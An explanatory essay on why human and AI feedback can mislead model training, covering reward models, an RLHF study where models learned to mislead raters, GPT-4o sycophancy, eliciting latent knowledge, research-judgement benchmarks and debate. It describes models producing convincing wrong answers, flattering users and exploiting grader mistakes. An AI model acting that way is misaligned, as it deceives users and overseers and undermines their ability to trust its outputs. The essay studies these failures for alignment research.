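Developers of chatbots have no record of whether most answers were good, so they ask people to compare two answers and choose the better one. They then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

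Training adjusts the network so that it gives a high probability to the choices raters made. If raters prefer answer A to answer B in 73% of comparisons, the best-fitting difference between the two scores is 1, and at 88% it is 2. With enough comparisons, random slips by individual raters average out, but a preference that most raters share, such as one for confident answers, becomes part of the score.

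Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. A penalty of strength β discourages it from moving far from its original behaviour. The chatbot that achieves the best balance gives each answer a probability proportional to

original probability × exp(r/β)

so a weaker penalty favours high-scoring answers more strongly.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are correct, 45% are obviously wrong and 5% are wrong but convincing. The reward model gives them scores of 1, 0 and 2. These scores mean raters prefer a correct answer to an obviously wrong one 73% of the time, and a convincing wrong answer to a correct one just as often.

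| Penalty β | Correct | Obviously wrong | Wrong but convincing | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 45% | 5% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 62% | 21% | 17% | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 54% | 7% | 40% | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 15% | 0.3% | 84% | 1.84 |

The average score rises in every row. Accuracy rises at first, because most of the original mistakes were obvious and training removes them. It then falls as convincing mistakes replace the correct answers. A developer who knew which answers were correct would choose a penalty near 1, but one who saw only the scores would have no reason to stop there.

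The raters apply the same standards throughout, but they make errors more often because the chatbot gives them harder cases. Convincing answers make up 10% of the wrong ones before training, 45% after training with a penalty of 1, and more than 99% with a penalty of 0.25. A developer who measured the raters' error rate only before training would greatly underestimate the rate after training.

### Raters before and after training

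*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes an experiment on this effect. People had a few minutes to judge whether a model's programs, or its answers to questions about a long text, were correct. The researchers then trained the model on an imperfect reward, like those developers use in practice, and asked people to judge its new output. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs, although the model had not improved at either task.

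The researchers also tried a reward without errors, given only if the model's answer was correct or its program passed all the unit tests. Accuracy rose, but people's approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, this reward did not improve the explanations, so people often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. Approval was a poor guide to accuracy in both experiments, since it rose when accuracy had not improved and changed little when it had.

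The models were from 2024 and the raters had little time, so the numbers may not apply to current systems. The arithmetic in the table applies to any model that can produce mistakes its raters prefer over correct answers.

The same problem appeared in everyday use in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Automated tests and a trial with users had given good results, though some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off.

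*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Participants in the experiments rated flattering replies higher, even though these replies made them less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. Training on such ratings would encourage more flattery.

One remedy is to collect new comparisons as the chatbot changes. This helps if the reward model predicts raters' preferences incorrectly, for instance because it was never trained on answers of a certain kind. It doesn't help in the example above, where the score of 2 correctly reflects what raters prefer.

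Another option is to replace human raters with an AI grader, which can read more and doesn't get tired. But a model can learn to exploit an AI grader's mistakes too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement.

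### Predicting the rater instead of the truth

People sometimes approve a wrong answer because they lack information that the model has. It would help if the model reported what it knows, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training on human labels may not teach it to do so.

The main example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what will happen in the vault, and people can watch through a camera. To find out what information the system has, the researchers train an extra part of it, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. The training labels come from people who have watched the video.

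A reporter could fit these labels by translating the system's information about the diamond. It could also fit them by predicting what a person who watched the video would believe. Christiano and colleagues call this second kind of reporter a human simulator. The two kinds give the same answer whenever the person would be right. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is there.

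The simulator always gives its teacher's answer, while the translator always gives the correct one. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 videos, the translator's answers differ from 100 labels and the simulator's from none, so training based only on fit to the labels favours the simulator. More labels of the same kind would increase its lead. Burns and colleagues' student models lost most of their advantage in this way when every question included the weak teacher's opinion.

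One reply is that the argument is about what could happen, not what usually will, because Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case. In practice, the model may already represent the truth in a form that is easy to read out, whereas to predict a person's belief it would also have to work out what that person would notice. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger student models did copy fewer of their teachers' mistakes, but those teachers were small AI models, and people's mistakes may be easier to predict.

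Developers could also train only on questions that people can answer reliably. If no labels are wrong, the simulator no longer has an advantage over the translator, because both fit the labels equally well. The result then depends on which one the model learns more easily, and developers can't tell from the labels which it has learned.

Measured outcomes can distinguish an accurate reporter from one that imitates human viewers, as long as they include cases that would fool the viewers. The vault's owners could stage some thefts with a photograph in front of the camera, or open the vault to check its contents after a random sample of videos. If 1 video in 100 would fool a viewer, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one such video, which a reporter that imitates viewers would get wrong.

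The checks don't rule out every simulator. A reporter that predicts what someone who opens the vault would believe could pass them, and it would still be wrong about a replica good enough to fool that person. The checks show that the reporter is more accurate than the viewers, but they give no evidence about cases that nobody can check.

### Judging research proposals

Some questions have no readily measured outcome to check an answer against. It may take years to learn whether a research project was worth doing, and if nobody carries it out, we may never find out. This matters for AI developers who want to automate safety research, because a model that chooses between projects needs some way to learn which ones are good.

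In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models predict experts' preferences between proposals for AI safety research. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions, then recruited 10 safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

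From these scores, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher had strong confidence in both scores and had scored the two at least two points apart. They treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with it 77% of the time, which is the estimate of human performance. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will often score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

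TASTE measures fidelity to experts, and the 77% is the experts' agreement with one another. To see how this relates to accuracy, suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert independently identifies it with probability q. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 77% when q is about 87%. A perfect judge would then also score 87%, because 13% of the labels would be wrong. If the experts shared a misconception, they could agree 77% of the time but be right much less often, so a perfect judge would score below 87%.

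A model could therefore score low because its judgement is better than the experts'. That is unlikely for most of these models, because Baig and colleagues found defects that don't depend on whether the experts were right. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, even though they were instructed not to. On 18 pairs written for the same question, hiding the question raised the models' agreement with the experts by 17 points.

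The researchers disagreed with each other for several reasons. In about a third of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing or not known about earlier work. In 23%, they expected different results, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease. Careful reading can fix the misunderstandings, and experiments could settle many of the disputes about results, but they can't determine how much novelty should count.

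Other tests also use judgement as the answer key. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and labelled with the reviewers' soundness scores. A larger set of labels makes scores more precise but does not remove errors that reviewers share.

### Tasks with known answers

Researchers can instead test judgement on problems where the result is easy to measure. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems from AI research. Each model or expert chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent ran every experiment. The score compares how much computing each needed to reach a given result.

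On TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the results of the best expert attempt at each problem with 2.3 times less computing. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the lead is uncertain. An earlier version, Opus 5, was close to chance on TASTE. The two results are compatible because TASTE tests whether a model can judge which problem is worth working on, while TasteVal supplies the problem.

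Tasks like these can test whether a model can improve a given number. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues that automating such tasks would speed up safety research, but that people still have to decide which numbers are worth improving. frmsaul also notes that some questions are hard to turn into a number, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

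Researchers can also test a supervision method on tasks with known answers, as in the weak-to-strong experiments, but a method that works on those tasks may fail on others.

### Delayed outcomes

A developer can also make predictions and score them when the results arrive. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI models the scientific literature up to 2025, had them write more than 90,000 proposals and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models did much worse than the human research communities, in the literature they cited and in the ideas they proposed.

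This can validate a prediction of what researchers will do, but it can't show that they chose well. An excellent proposal that nobody else thought of would get a low score. *TastyBench* uses a different delayed outcome, the rate at which a paper collects citations. It found that frontier models were bad at predicting this rate, but suggests that citations may be a flawed measure of whether a project was a good choice. Like health costs, citations are easy to count but may differ systematically from what people want to measure.

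The success of an experiment is a better outcome to measure, but it can be measured only for proposals that someone carries out. As with the bank's loans, finding out whether the rejected proposals deserved rejection would require carrying out a random sample of them.

### More time and more help

Raters in TASTE spent about six minutes reading and scoring each proposal and another four discussing it. More time should reduce misreadings, and a careful panel can provide a reference for checking quick ratings, as the committee of retina specialists did for the doctors' grades. But this comparison only measures agreement with careful opinion, so it can't detect mistakes that the panel would make too.

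Baig and colleagues report that agreement rose from 53% for all initial preferences to 68% for preferences that raters held with strong confidence after discussion. The discussion may not account for most of that increase. Across all confidence levels, agreement was 53% before discussion and 49% after. Among preferences held with strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%, but chance could explain this rise because there were only 76 such comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

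Even a clear rise in agreement would not prove that raters had become more accurate. One persuasive colleague can lead two people to the same wrong answer. An AI assistant that helps every rater can do this on a larger scale, because its mistakes reach all of them.

### Debate

In a debate, two AI models argue for different answers and a person or a weaker model decides between them. The hope is that a false claim is easier to expose than to defend, so the judge can reach the right answer despite knowing less than the debaters.

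Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a story that the judges couldn't. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one, while AI judges answered 76% and 48% correctly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that debate helped when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. On other tasks, debate's advantage over letting the judge answer alone was less consistent.

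When debaters argue about a story, they can quote it, and the judge can check their claims against the text. A dispute about whether a safety technique will work on a future model has no such text, and both debaters may share the same wrong assumption. The 88% is also known only because the questions had correct answers. A test of debate on research proposals would therefore need some projects that people had already carried out, with results that the debaters and the judge didn't know.
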